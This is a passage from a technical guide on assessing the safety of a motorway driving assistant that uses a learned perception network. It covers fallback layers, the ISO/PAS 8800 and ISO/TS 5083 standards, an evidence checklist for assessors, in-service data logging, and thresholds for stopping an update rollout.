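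*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses several layers instead. If a new plan fails the check, the car continues with its last planned path, then tries a fail-safe path, and finally makes an emergency stop that nobody has checked. The motorway assistant needs neither method, because its braking rule is simple enough to prove before the car leaves the factory. A run-time check becomes worthwhile if the team later adds lane changes.

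### A checklist for the assessor

Two recent standards help an assessor organise the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned part, including its requirements, data, testing and supervision after release. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of whole automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. A supervised assistant is outside its scope, but the same questions apply. In a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, Erz (2026) finds structural gaps in current safety standards for automated driving, proposes a process that continues from development into operation, and applies it to a level 4 motorway pilot.

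The table matches each question to the standard whose subject fits it best. The numbers are this section's examples for the motorway assistant, not requirements of either standard.

| Question for the team | Convincing evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| What must the network detect, and in which conditions? | A list of obstacles, roads and weather with a permitted miss rate for each | ISO/PAS 8800 |
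| Do the data cover these conditions? | Counts for each condition, and test scenes that the network never saw in training | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| How often does the network miss a stopped car? | 30,000 typical encounters without a miss, to support one in 10,000 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| What has the team proved about the fallback? | A machine-checked proof, with a measurement for every assumption | ISO/TS 5083 |
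| Does the switchover meet its deadlines? | Timed results for every injected fault, including broken connections | ISO/TS 5083 |
| How often does the fallback brake without need? | At most one false intervention in 10,000 hours, counted on public roads | ISO/TS 5083 |
| How many of the network's misses does the radar share? | A joint test with the exact software versions on sale | Both |
| What has changed since the last assessment? | A new joint test after any change to the network, brakes, tyres or bumper | Both |
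| Who watches the cars after the sale? | A named team with the authority to withdraw an update | Both |

For the last point, the cars have to record the right data in service:

- every switchover and every braking by the fallback, with the trigger, the place, the software version, and the sensor readings and both channels' commands from ten seconds before to ten seconds after;
- every time the driver brakes or swerves hard while the fallback stays inactive, because this may be a missed intervention;
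- every time the driver cancels the fallback's braking with the accelerator, because this may be a false one;
- the deceleration commanded and the deceleration achieved, to test the assumptions about grip and delay;
- late commands, missing live signals and failed self-tests;
- hours and kilometres driven with each software version, by road type and weather, because a count of events gives no rate without them.

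The team should decide before the cars go on sale which figures would make it act. At one false intervention per 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive one hour a day will have about ten a day. Twenty or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 290, so if that many occur the day after an update, the team should stop the rollout until it has found the cause.
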